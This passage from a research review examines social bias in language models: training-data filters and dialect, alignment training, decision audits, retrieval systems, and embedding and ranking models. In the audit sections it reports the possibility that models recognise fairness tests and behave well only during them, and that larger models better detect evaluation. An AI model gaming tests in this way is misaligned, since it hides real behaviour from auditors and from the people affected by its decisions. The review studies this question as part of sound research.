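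A made-up example shows how much depends on the standard. Suppose that 70% of the doctors in a training dataset are men, that 55% of the country's doctors are men, and that a model writes "he" for 80% of doctors whose sex the prompt leaves open. The model then overstates the share of men by:

- 10 percentage points, compared with its training data
- 25 points, compared with the country's doctors
- 30 points, compared with an even split

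An engineer who reduced the figure to 70% would have removed all the bias by Goldberg's descriptive standard, but would have left 15 points of bias relative to actual doctors. Any single figure for bias therefore depends on a choice of standard. Kim and colleagues chose an even split, so zero on their scale means as many women as men. A model that accurately reflected a historical record full of famous men would get a negative score.

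No experiment can show which standard is right. That depends on how the system is used, and both sides of the exchange came close to agreeing on this. A historian's tool, for example, can reasonably follow a different standard from a public search engine.

### Can alignment training remove what the data put in?

Goldberg would correct output in the application, but chatbot companies now do much of this work inside the model, through alignment training. People, or another model, rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that rated well. A developer who can't read hundreds of billions of words can still decide how a model ought to answer, and doesn't need a clean dataset. Exposure to prejudice during initial training may even help, since a model has to recognise a stereotype to avoid it. If alignment training works well enough, the bias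 of web text matters much less than Bender and colleagues feared.

Somebody has to set the standard and check the result, as with the fine-tuning that Bender and colleagues considered for value lock. Whoever writes the raters' instructions has to say what counts as a harmful answer, and people disagree about that.

Some biases also don't show in any single answer. A rater has no reason to object when a chatbot names Usain Bolt as a famous athlete, because the skew toward men appears only across hundreds of answers. Kim and colleagues report main results for six models, all trained to follow instructions, and all six still named men more often, with scores from −0.51 to −0.67. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

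The same models differed much more on politics. They were asked to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement, and a score of −1 meant always choosing the liberal one. The largest Llama model scored −0.81, while Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.00. The two were close on gender, at −0.57 and −0.51, so a model can be balanced on one subject and skewed on another. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with versions from before this training, as other researchers have, so their figures can't show how much of either result the training caused.

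Alignment training also leaves a gap in search, because it works on a model's written answers and an embedding model produces none. A company could carefully align its chatbot and still connect it to a retriever that had received no such training.

### What is harmful, to whom and why

Blodgett and colleagues take the harm from language technology seriously but find most research on it too vague to help. Their survey predates "Stochastic Parrots", but the criticism applies to much of the work that tests that paper's claims.

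One of their examples is the phrase "racial bias", which researchers have used for three different findings. In some embeddings, names common among African Americans are closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans. Some programs that rate the emotion in a sentence give different scores when only the name changes. And programs that detect toxic language rate tweets as more offensive if they have features of African-American English. The first two findings concern text that mentions Black people, while the third concerns text that Black people are likely to have written, so fixing one problem would not necessarily affect the others. Of the papers in the survey, 32% gave no ethical reason for their work, and often presented bias as a problem of accuracy.

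Blodgett and colleagues use the third finding to show how a fuller account covers harms that an engineer looking only at a gap in accuracy would mostly miss. If a detector overrates the offensiveness of African-American English, platforms will delete more of its speakers' posts. The speakers then have less opportunity to use their dialect, or must put effort into writing differently. The detector's scores may also support the old, false belief that the dialect is bad English, which already disadvantages its speakers in schools, housing and courts.

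They recommend that researchers draw on what linguists and sociologists know about language and social hierarchy, work with the affected communities, and state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. They add that technical fixes usually assume the system should exist, and that researchers should question this too.

Bender and colleagues do better than most by this standard. They name the people at risk and describe how the harm would reach them, but they don't measure it. Much of the experimental literature measures skew without describing how it would harm people. Kim and colleagues, for example, say that the skews they study could cause representational harm, but they measure skew only in documents and answers and don't study readers.

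Such limited studies are still worth doing. An experimenter who changes "he" to "she" in a document and sees it drop ten places has learned something true about the ranker, whichever theory of harm is right. Engineers need that result before they can fix anything. The objection applies when someone concludes from the measurement alone that people were harmed.

### The case for retrieval as a remedy

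In December 2021, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* introduced a system called RETRO and responded to Bender and colleagues by name. RETRO splits text into chunks. For each chunk, an unmodified copy of BERT finds similar passages in a database of up to 1.7 trillion tokens, and the generator uses them to continue the text. RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text better than the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on most parts of a standard test collection. A developer might therefore be able to use a much smaller and cheaper generator.

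The case for retrieval starts from the fact that the text in the database stays outside the model. This allows several things that are difficult once a model has absorbed text into its parameters:

- **Updating.** Replacing the database is orders of magnitude cheaper than training the model again, so a company could keep up with new language and norms. This answers the problem of value lock.
- **Removal.** If certain passages lead to biased or toxic output, an engineer can delete them from the database afterwards.
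- **Inspection.** A developer can look up which passages the generator received for a given answer. Lewis and colleagues likewise describe the memory of their RAG system as readable and writable by people.

Lewis and colleagues had already shown that replacing the documents could update their system's answers without retraining the generator. They listed 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% or less.

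This is good evidence that a system can pick up new facts, but value lock concerns how people describe and connect events, which is less definite. An updated copy of Wikipedia would contain the articles that editors wrote or revised as Black Lives Matter grew, but a generator could still summarise them in its older vocabulary. The retriever could also be out of date. RETRO searched with an unchanged BERT, and an embedding model trained before a movement coined its terms may represent those terms poorly and so fail to find texts that use them.

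Retrieval also reduces documentation debt, but only partly. At a pace that would take 2,800 years to read Switch-C's training data, the Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used would take about 48 years, and RETRO's largest database would take tens of thousands. Nobody can inspect such a collection as a whole, but people can check the few passages behind a particular answer, and a hospital or library that retrieves only from its own documents can describe them properly. The generator still retains what it learned from its own training data, whether or not that data is documented.

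Kim and colleagues give three reasons for correcting the embedding model before the generator or the documents. The embedding model is usually much smaller than the generator, so training it takes less computation. Theirs had 109 million parameters, while the largest generator they tested had 405 billion. Further training can also damage a generator's writing, whereas changing the embedding model leaves the generator intact. Finally, deleting documents to balance a collection throws away information.

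Changing an embedding model saves less work than one would expect from the parameter counts, because engineers must usually recompute the embeddings of the whole document collection to match the new model. They can avoid this by reordering the results after the search instead. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the retriever unchanged and picks the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias of the answer below a set limit. The method needs enough documents about each group to choose from.

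### The case that retrieval adds another carrier

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, the RETRO paper, also briefly warns that, without careful analysis, retrieval may worsen the biases in the data, and that the selection of documents can add a bias of its own. A RAG system usually has at least two models that learned from web text, compared with one in a chatbot without retrieval, plus a document collection that somebody had to choose.

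The embedding model, the document collection and the generator can be biased in different directions. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a famous singer. An embedding model biased towards men may favour a document on Michael Jackson, while a collection biased towards women makes one on Whitney Houston more likely to be retrieved. The generator's own bias then affects the answer it writes from whichever document is retrieved. These biases may add up or partly cancel, and an engineer who has measured each one separately can't reliably predict which will happen.

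Document collections have gaps too. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) calls Wikipedia one of the most common collections in RAG research. Few of Wikipedia's contributors are women, so retrieving from it replaces the skew of the whole web with that of one site. Lewis and colleagues concede that neither Wikipedia nor any other source is likely to be free of bias. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* also considers how RAG would be affected if language models altered Wikipedia's articles. Bender and colleagues expected machine-written stereotypes to return through the training data of later models. A document collection could bring those stereotypes back much sooner, because no model would need new training.

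The choice of collection affects how toxic a retrieval model's output is. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) compared RETRO with a similar GPT model that had no retrieval. When RETRO retrieved from the raw web text it was trained on, its output was more toxic than GPT's. The retrieved passages had an average toxicity score of 0.177, against 0.146 for the text RETRO wrote. Retrieving from Wikipedia, whose passages scored 0.132, helped only slightly, with an estimated 35% chance of a toxic output compared with GPT's 37%. Toxicity is also easier to detect than the unequal ranking of two polite biographies.

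Finally, users can't see what the retriever left out. If ten passages reach the generator, someone who reads an answer about great surgeons can check the sources it cites, but can't tell from them that a biography of a woman ranked eleventh. Bender and colleagues made the same point about classifiers.

Defenders of retrieval can fairly reply that the company running the system can look up every document's rank, repeat a query with the names changed, and see which documents move up or down. It can't examine a generator's parameters as directly. Retrieval thus makes bias easier for the operator to trace, but the public still can't see it, so any benefit depends on operators checking for bias or letting outsiders check.

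### Where the views part

Most of the people in these disputes agree that web text contains prejudice and that models can learn it. They also agree, for the most part, that a collection of documents is easier to change than a trained model. Their remaining differences over values, such as whether a model ought to mirror its data, need a decision by whoever builds or regulates the system. Other differences turn on facts:

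- Does the amount of training data affect bias when its quality stays the same? Goldberg expects that it does not. Researchers could train one model on samples of different sizes from a single source.
- Does curation reduce a model's bias, or mainly replace it with the curators' own? Two teams with different politics could curate the same source separately, and researchers could compare the resulting models.
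- Does alignment training remove a learned association, or only keep it out of the answers that raters see? The association should then also disappear from tasks the training never covered, including those where bias shows only over many answers.
- How much of the skew in search results comes from the embedding model, and how much from the documents? In a collection with equally good documents about men and women, any remaining preference must come from the retriever.
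- When retrieved documents contradict a stereotype that the generator has learned, which of the two does the answer follow? The case for retrieval as a remedy needs the documents to win most of the time.
- Can engineers correct a retriever without making its results less relevant, and does the correction hold for new queries and other document collections?
- Do people who read biased answers, or whom a biased ranking places lower, end up worse off? Blodgett and colleagues would put this question first.

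## Is the hierarchy in the training data, and does it survive alignment training?

"Stochastic Parrots" inferred what web text contains mainly from surveys of who writes it. Researchers have since examined the datasets directly, and others have tested trained models for an encoded social hierarchy, a learned tendency to treat some social groups as the default, or as more able or worthy than others. Both kinds of study depend on a measuring tool, such as a program that guesses a writer's dialect or a test that changes only a job applicant's name. Several striking results look weaker once researchers check the tool.

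### What the early filters removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, tested the filtering step on C4, the dataset used to train Switch-C. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", was on the team. They compared C4 with a version made the same way but without the banned-word filter. The filter had removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), so the removed documents were longer than average.

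C4's makers wanted the list to remove offensive language. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to get a document removed. They read a small sample of the removed documents containing these words and judged 36% of those with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

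The team's best-known result is that the banned-word list removed documents at different rates depending on their dialect. It removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African-American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned. Other researchers had built the classifier from 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from. In the four-stage formula given earlier, these rates make r₄ about 1.6 (0.938 divided by 0.58), so white-aligned documents were about 1.6 times as likely as African-American English documents to pass this one filter.

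That figure depends on the classifier, which later turned out to be unreliable on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African-American English read C4 documents that the same classifier had assigned to their dialect. The speakers recognised features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the classifier scored at 0.5 to 0.6 probability, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The 42% therefore covers a mixture of dialect and web clutter. Deas and colleagues also ran a program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the "be" that marks a habit in "He be driving". All 17 were rarer in C4 with the banned-word list applied than without it. The list does seem to remove the dialect disproportionately, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

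OpenAI never released the classifier it used to select web pages for GPT-3, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. They ran their version on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched each school to data on its area. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas received higher scores.

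Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and a move from an entirely urban county to an entirely rural one with a fall of about seven. Together, the social factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style often mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored five points lower. The filter did not score reliable news sources higher than unreliable ones, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. It gave higher scores to writing that resembled news and encyclopedia articles, and students in well-off areas more often write that way.

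### Newer training data

Developers now use other filters, and researchers have audited several newer datasets, all of them public. Companies such as OpenAI keep the data behind their main models secret, so outsiders can't check whether the same patterns hold there.

Deas and colleagues examined 12 public datasets. The dialect classifier found African-American English in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama and 0.18% of those in RedPajama-v2, which was filtered much less. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, the share was 0.0009%. The team also ran 16 filters on equal numbers of documents labelled African-American and white-aligned English, and 13 of the filters gave the African-American documents lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising if filters disadvantage the dialect because it doesn't resemble Wikipedia.

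The result for the 16 filters has the same weakness as the 42% figure. The test documents all had a classifier probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 the annotators recognised the dialect in fewer than a third of such documents. Some of the filters may have been giving low scores to lists of rappers' names, as a good filter should. A test on documents by known speakers of both dialects would settle whether the filters penalise the dialect itself.

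The audit's most important finding may be that, of the filtered C4 documents in which annotators found features of African-American English, they thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written. Others were marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect, such as one that read "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the documents the classifier labelled as African-American English overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this material could learn a caricature of the dialect, and collecting more of the same would not help. "Stochastic Parrots" mostly discusses whose text is missing, but text in which outsiders imitate a group can also misrepresent it.

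Filters also remove text at different rates depending on the writer's occupation and region. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, on which people and organisations describe themselves, and applied ten filters to other pages from the same sites. One widely used set of rules, which checks features such as length, repetition and symbols, removed 31% of pages from East Asian sites and 26% from North American ones. The differences between occupations were much larger, with 42% of pages removed for jewellery designers and 16% for counsellors. Shop pages that mainly list products tend to fail such rules, whoever runs the shop.

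FineWeb-Edu's filter also responds to a document's form. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) rewrote documents in the format of Wikipedia articles, and the filter reversed its decision on about 7% of them. A writer who knows how encyclopedia articles are written therefore has a small advantage over someone who has the same things to say but doesn't know those conventions.

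The largest recent audit, Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), counted 1,813 pairs of matching American and British spellings and words in six training datasets. American forms made up between 73% (Wikipedia) and 87% (a collection of books). In 21 public datasets for alignment training, they made up 76% overall and 81% in the sets that teach a model which answers people prefer or consider safe. Models wrote American English unless told otherwise, and did not always switch when asked for British English. The study documents one group's usage becoming the default at every stage of development. However, it doesn't compare these shares with the number of people who write each variety, and British English is not a marginalised variety.

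*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the gender balance of occupations in training data with that in the US workforce. The study used Dolma, the public dataset of about three trillion tokens used to train the language model OLMo. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words were more common for only 28 occupations, led by "homemaker" at 85%. Overall, women had a smaller share of these sentences than of the jobs in US labour statistics.

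Dolma thus under-represents working women compared with the real workforce, as one would expect from the 2021 argument. But Bender and colleagues' claim was about opinions, such as misogynistic and white supremacist views. None of these audits compares the share of such views in a dataset with their share in an opinion survey, so that claim remains untested.

### From the data to the model

Dodge and colleagues took a first step towards linking training data to model behaviour. They gave a question-answering model trained on C4 about 294,000 questions, each about two people of different ethnicities. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman attended classes together, and the model had to say which of them drove badly. The model tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. C4 had a similar skew: of the positive or negative words in paragraphs containing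 "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". C4's articles from Al Jazeera did not show this gap, which suggests that the choice of sources could change what a model learns. Dodge and colleagues did not test this by training a model on different sources, and they say they have not shown a causal link.

Thaler and colleagues had OLMo write more than three million texts about their 220 occupations. When the model had not yet had alignment training, the share of women in its texts closely followed the share in Dolma but was slightly lower. This supports steps 5 and 6 of the 2021 argument, that models learn associations from their data and may amplify them, although the amplification was small. Two aligned versions of the model wrote about women more often but still placed them mainly in stereotypically female jobs.

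Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, through alignment training. Its developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose results a program can check. Gadhia and colleagues asked the model at each stage for 2,400 stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender, and used another language model to infer the gender each story implied.

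The odds that the main character was a woman rose to 2.31 times those of the untuned model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man:

new odds = old odds × 3.14

If half the people the untuned model portrayed in an occupation were women, the finished model would raise that share to about 76%. A starting share of 5% would rise only to about 14%. The stories roughly follow this pattern. In most of the 15 occupations, the finished model portrayed a higher share of women than the US workforce has, but carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male, and nurses and secretaries were the most likely to be women. Training raised the share of women overall but kept the stereotypical order of the occupations.

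Alignment training may not have caused the whole rise. An untuned model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to continue, but asked the later versions to write one. The different prompts may account for some of the change, and the same problem affects Thaler and colleagues' comparison. The three tuned versions got the same prompt, but the uncertainty ranges of their odds overlap widely, so the steady climb from stage to stage could be chance.

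Word counts did not predict the result. In the data for the first stage of alignment training, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Someone who had read the dataset's documentation would probably have expected more male characters. This is a problem for the remedy "Stochastic Parrots" proposes, because outsiders who learn from documentation what went into a model may still not know what it will do.

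Gadhia and colleagues also scored how favourably each story portrayed its main character. Stories about teachers scored highest and those about mechanics lowest, 2.15 standard deviations apart, and characters with a university degree scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those without. In the untuned model, women scored 0.20 higher than men. Some of the difference between occupations may come from the scoring program, which is itself a language model trained on people's judgements and may be biased against mechanics. If the difference is real, the model's hierarchy depends much more on job and schooling than on gender.

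### Prejudice that open questions miss

A chatbot that has learned to answer questions about race politely may still treat people differently when nobody mentions race. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They borrowed the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge what the speakers are like.

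In the version for language models, the researchers show a model a text in either African-American English or standard American English and ask it to predict something about the writer, without mentioning race. In one setting, the standard text is a translation of the other, so if a model gave the word "lazy" a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, the difference must come from the dialect. In another setting, the texts also differ in content, as they would in real life, which allows for prejudices that depend on dialect and content together. The researchers then used the method to study decisions about employment and criminal justice.

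The models spoke well of African Americans when asked directly, but associated highly negative traits with people who wrote in African-American English. Lukk (2026), summarizing this work in *FairFund-Bench*, notes that training on human feedback appeared to widen the gap between the models' direct answers and these associations. These results are the best evidence that alignment training can hide a prejudice without removing it, but the models tested are now at least two years old.

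Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They argued that asking a model to compare several people or groups reveals more about such associations than asking it to judge one at a time, and better predicts the model's decisions. If so, a model could pass a test in which it rates applicants one at a time and still favour one group when it has to choose between applicants.

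### Why audits of decisions disagree

Most audits of decisions give a model the same application under different names, some more common among Black or white Americans, or among men or women, and compare the results. The findings of such audits have conflicted for years. Lukk's review includes a 2024 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues in which 11 models favoured women and ethnic minorities over equally qualified white candidates. Alejandro Salinas and colleagues found the opposite in similar tasks with some of the same models. Huy Nghiem and colleagues found both directions in one study. Two models picked female names more often when choosing from a set of candidates, but offered women less when asked for a salary for each candidate.

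Lukk suspected that the question's format was responsible. FairFund-Bench consists of 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, written by hand in the style of crowdfunding campaigns. Lukk had 14 models rate single appeals from 1 to 5, rank several appeals by priority, and divide $10,000 among several claimants. Some sets of appeals were identical except for the names, which made the comparison obvious. In others, the claimants also had different stories, and Lukk rotated the names so that every demographic group appeared equally often with every story overall.

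The format did change the results. When the models rated single appeals, claimants with Black names received 0.09 points more than those with white names, and Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly less than that. When the models ranked appeals, Asian claimants came out 0.067 places lower than white ones, while Black claimants were level with them. The division of money depended on whether the comparison was disguised:

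| | Obvious comparison | Disguised comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits by the median model, race | 100% | 2% |
| Equal splits by the median model, gender | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap, race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap, gender | $25 | $102 |

One interpretation is that the models recognise a bias test and behave well during it. As Lukk acknowledges, the equal splits do not require this explanation, because two people with the same story should get the same amount. The larger gaps in the disguised comparisons are harder to explain otherwise, but they may overstate the bias. They are averages of absolute amounts, so they do not show which group lost money, and random variation can only increase them. The disguised comparisons also have more random variation because their stories differ.

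In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) repeated the experiment in hiring, lending and medical triage, with better controls. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One control used applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Another used disguised comparisons in which all the names came from the same group, which shows how large a gap can arise by chance.

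They planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance, and none showed a reliable difference after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on the five-point scale. This gap was about half of Lukk's figure and was not reliable after the correction. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. With extra data for hiring, the researchers could rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk had found in rankings. They had too little data to rule it out for rankings in lending and triage.

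The control with hobbies weakens the idea that models make a show of fairness specifically when race is involved. All five models gave tied ranks to every set of identical applications, whether the names suggested different races or only the hobbies differed. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time in both cases. We therefore can't tell from the ties whether the models were being fair or reacting to a test. The disguised comparisons are more informative because the models, when asked to describe them in their own words, called only 2% of them tests of fairness. The models still showed no reliable preference in these comparisons.

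Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. These estimates are too uncertain to say that order matters more than race or gender, but an audit that happened to list white names first more often could easily report an effect of position as racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to do much worse because the schedule had given Black names weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When they distributed the applications evenly, the gap disappeared. Older audits with less careful designs may contain undetected errors of this kind.

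The studies still use different tasks, and Lukk's charity appeals, which involve blame and sympathy, may leave more room for prejudice than a credit file does. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran the original appeals on their five models, both of Lukk's effects pointed in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The models have also changed. Vohra and Ravikiran cite 2026 résumé tests by Zhenyu Gao and colleagues in which the direction of racial bias differed between older and newer models.

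### Bigger models

Kim and colleagues' comparison of three Llama models had already suggested that parameter count matters little for gender bias. FairFund-Bench allows a similar comparison among newer chatbots. Lukk's overall score for bias by race and gender ranges only from 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations across the 14 models. Anthropic's large, medium and small models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) all score 0.03, as do GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. Google's smallest model shows slightly less bias than its largest.

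Model size did go with a different hierarchy, based on the reason an appeal gave for the claimant's trouble. On average, someone who had lost a job because of weak sales received $469 more than someone who had quit, who in turn received $691 more than someone fired for missing shifts because of drinking. These gaps are several times larger than any gap by race or gender, and they were widest in the larger models. On Lukk's scale for how closely a model follows common human judgements about who deserves help, Opus 4.6 scores 1.30 and Haiku 4.5 scores 0.79, while Google's largest and smallest models score 1.33 and 0.46.

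Whether this counts as bias depends on the standard, as in the dispute over doctors' pronouns. A charity might want to prioritize people who can't be blamed for their situation. But societies often look down on people with addictions, and "Stochastic Parrots" cites BERT's association of mental illness with drug addiction as an example of harmful bias. By that standard, the larger models reproduce a social hierarchy more faithfully than the smaller ones. The comparison can't show that size is the cause, because the models in a family may also differ in their data and alignment training.

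Larger models may also be harder to test. Lukk cites research in which larger models were better at telling that they were being evaluated. If that ability affects their answers, an obvious bias test will understate bias most in the largest models.

### Removed, hidden or reversed?

If alignment training had removed the hierarchy, every test would show groups being treated equally. The newest models come close to this in decisions where a name is the only sign of a person's race or gender. The strongest evidence is Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised hiring comparisons, because the models seldom identified them as fairness tests and the researchers could rule out even quite small penalties. For a company that uses such a model to score résumés, the order of the résumés is probably a bigger risk than the names on them.

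Some evidence also suggests a partial reversal of the hierarchy. OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of most occupations would suggest, although the carpenters in its stories were still men. Minority names had a small advantage when models rated people one at a time, but a difference of 0.05 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale would seldom change a decision.

The view that alignment training hides the hierarchy, rather than removing it, fits the widest range of results, though this does not mean that models conceal their views on purpose. Alignment training has had the most effect on the cases that developers and auditors check, such as obvious comparisons between named groups. The associations remain in areas they check less often: the dialect a person writes in, the gender linked to each job, and how favourably a story portrays a mechanic. Dialect is the cue most closely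 tied to race of these, but the evidence on it comes from models from 2024 and earlier. A matched-guise test on current models, with Vohra and Ravikiran's controls, could change this conclusion. If applicants who write in African-American English did as well as others, removal would become the better explanation for race as a whole.

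## Do embedding models and rankers carry social bias themselves?

The newest chatbots treat job applicants with Black and white names almost equally, but a chatbot may not be the first program to process a résumé. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring process based on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring. An embedding model compares every résumé with the job posting, and a language model then summarises the closest matches. Alignment training doesn't change the embedding model, so researchers have to test it separately.

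### How an association becomes a rank

Suppose that an embedding has only two positions. The first tracks skill at a certain job and the second tracks gender, with texts about men on the positive side. A job posting that doesn't mention gender becomes the query (1, 0.3), because the model associates this kind of job with men. A man and a woman with equal skills apply, and their CVs lie at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, −0.2). The dot products are:

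man: 1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.96

woman: 1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.84

The man ranks higher. Cosine similarity gives the same order because the two vectors are equally long. The woman would need a skill value of 1.02, 13% more than the man's, to tie with him.

The gap of 0.12 moves her down one place for every other applicant who scores between 0.84 and 0.96. Real scores can be very close together. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that the cosine similarity between job descriptions and résumés was on average only 0.0437 higher for résumés from the right occupation than for those from the wrong one. When scores are this close, even a small shift caused by a name could move an applicant many places.

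Years before dense retrieval became common, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) described how gender bias in embeddings could affect search rankings. In its example, someone searches for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages. A search engine using embeddings that place "John" closer than "Mary" to computing terms would rank John's page above Mary's. This was a thought experiment, and the paper's evidence concerned single words.

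### Associations between words

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word2vec embeddings that Google had trained on news articles, in which each word has a fixed list of 300 numbers. Subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" gives a vector that points roughly from female to male, and this vector is similar to the one from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The researchers also ranked occupations along the direction from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the male end.

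They counted a word's gendered position as bias only if gender was not part of the word's definition. "Brother" should lie nearer to "man" because a brother is male by definition, but a nurse can be of any gender. They also found indirect associations. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because the texts link both receptionists and softball with women. An employer who deletes names and pronouns from résumés may therefore still leave plenty of information about gender in the listed hobbies.

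Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan turned such comparisons into a standard measure in 2017, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses two sets of target words, such as X = {programmer, engineer} and Y = {nurse, teacher}, and two sets of attribute words, such as A = {he, man} and B = {she, woman}. The association of one word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

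s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test then compares the two sets of target words:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y

Suppose the associations are 0.10 for "programmer", 0.06 for "engineer", −0.12 for "nurse" and −0.04 for "teacher". S is then 0.16 − (−0.16), or 0.32. To check whether chance could explain this, a researcher assigns the four words to the two pairs in every possible way. Only the original of the six assignments gives a value as high as 0.32, so the p-value is 1/6, which is weak evidence even though the associations separate the two pairs perfectly.

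Caliskan and colleagues used longer word lists. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that they found embeddings trained on large public text collections consistently reproduced biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into categories. But *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes many studies of this type for still using small word lists and no neutral control words. Without controls, a researcher can't tell whether "nurse" is unusually close to "she" or whether most words are closer to either "she" or "he" by a similar amount.

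This research confirms that embeddings absorb social associations from text, as Bender and colleagues argued. It doesn't involve queries, documents or rankings.

### Neural rankers against BM25

BM25 has no learned associations, so its results show how much skew the queries and documents produce by themselves. *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020) compared BM25 with six neural rankers, including two versions of BERT, which reordered BM25's results. The document collection had 8.8 million passages, and the queries were real questions from Bing. Paid workers sorted the questions, and the researchers used the 1,765 that didn't refer to any gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

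They listed 32 words for each gender and checked which of the retrieved passages contained any of them. In the simplest version of their measure, called rank bias, m(d) is 1 if passage d contains a male word and 0 if it doesn't, and f(d) is the same for female words. For the top t results of a query:

RaB = (1/t) × Σᵢ [m(dᵢ) − f(dᵢ)]

The researchers then averaged this over all queries. For the top ten results, BM25 scored 0.039, so an average list had 0.39 more passages with male words than with female words. The smaller BERT model scored 0.056, a difference of one extra passage in about every six lists. But the neural rankers consistently leaned further towards male words than BM25, in all but four of 96 comparisons. Rankers that started from pre-trained word embeddings also tended to be more skewed than copies that started from random numbers.

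These figures probably overstate the skew of ordinary searches, because Rekabsaz and Schedl chose questions from those with the most skewed results. That choice has less effect on the comparison between rankers, but relevance may affect it more. BERT was much better than BM25 at placing a correct passage near the top, so if the correct passages contained more male words, a better ranker would look more biased. To separate gender from relevance, a researcher has to change the gender in a document and leave everything else the same.

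### The name on a résumé

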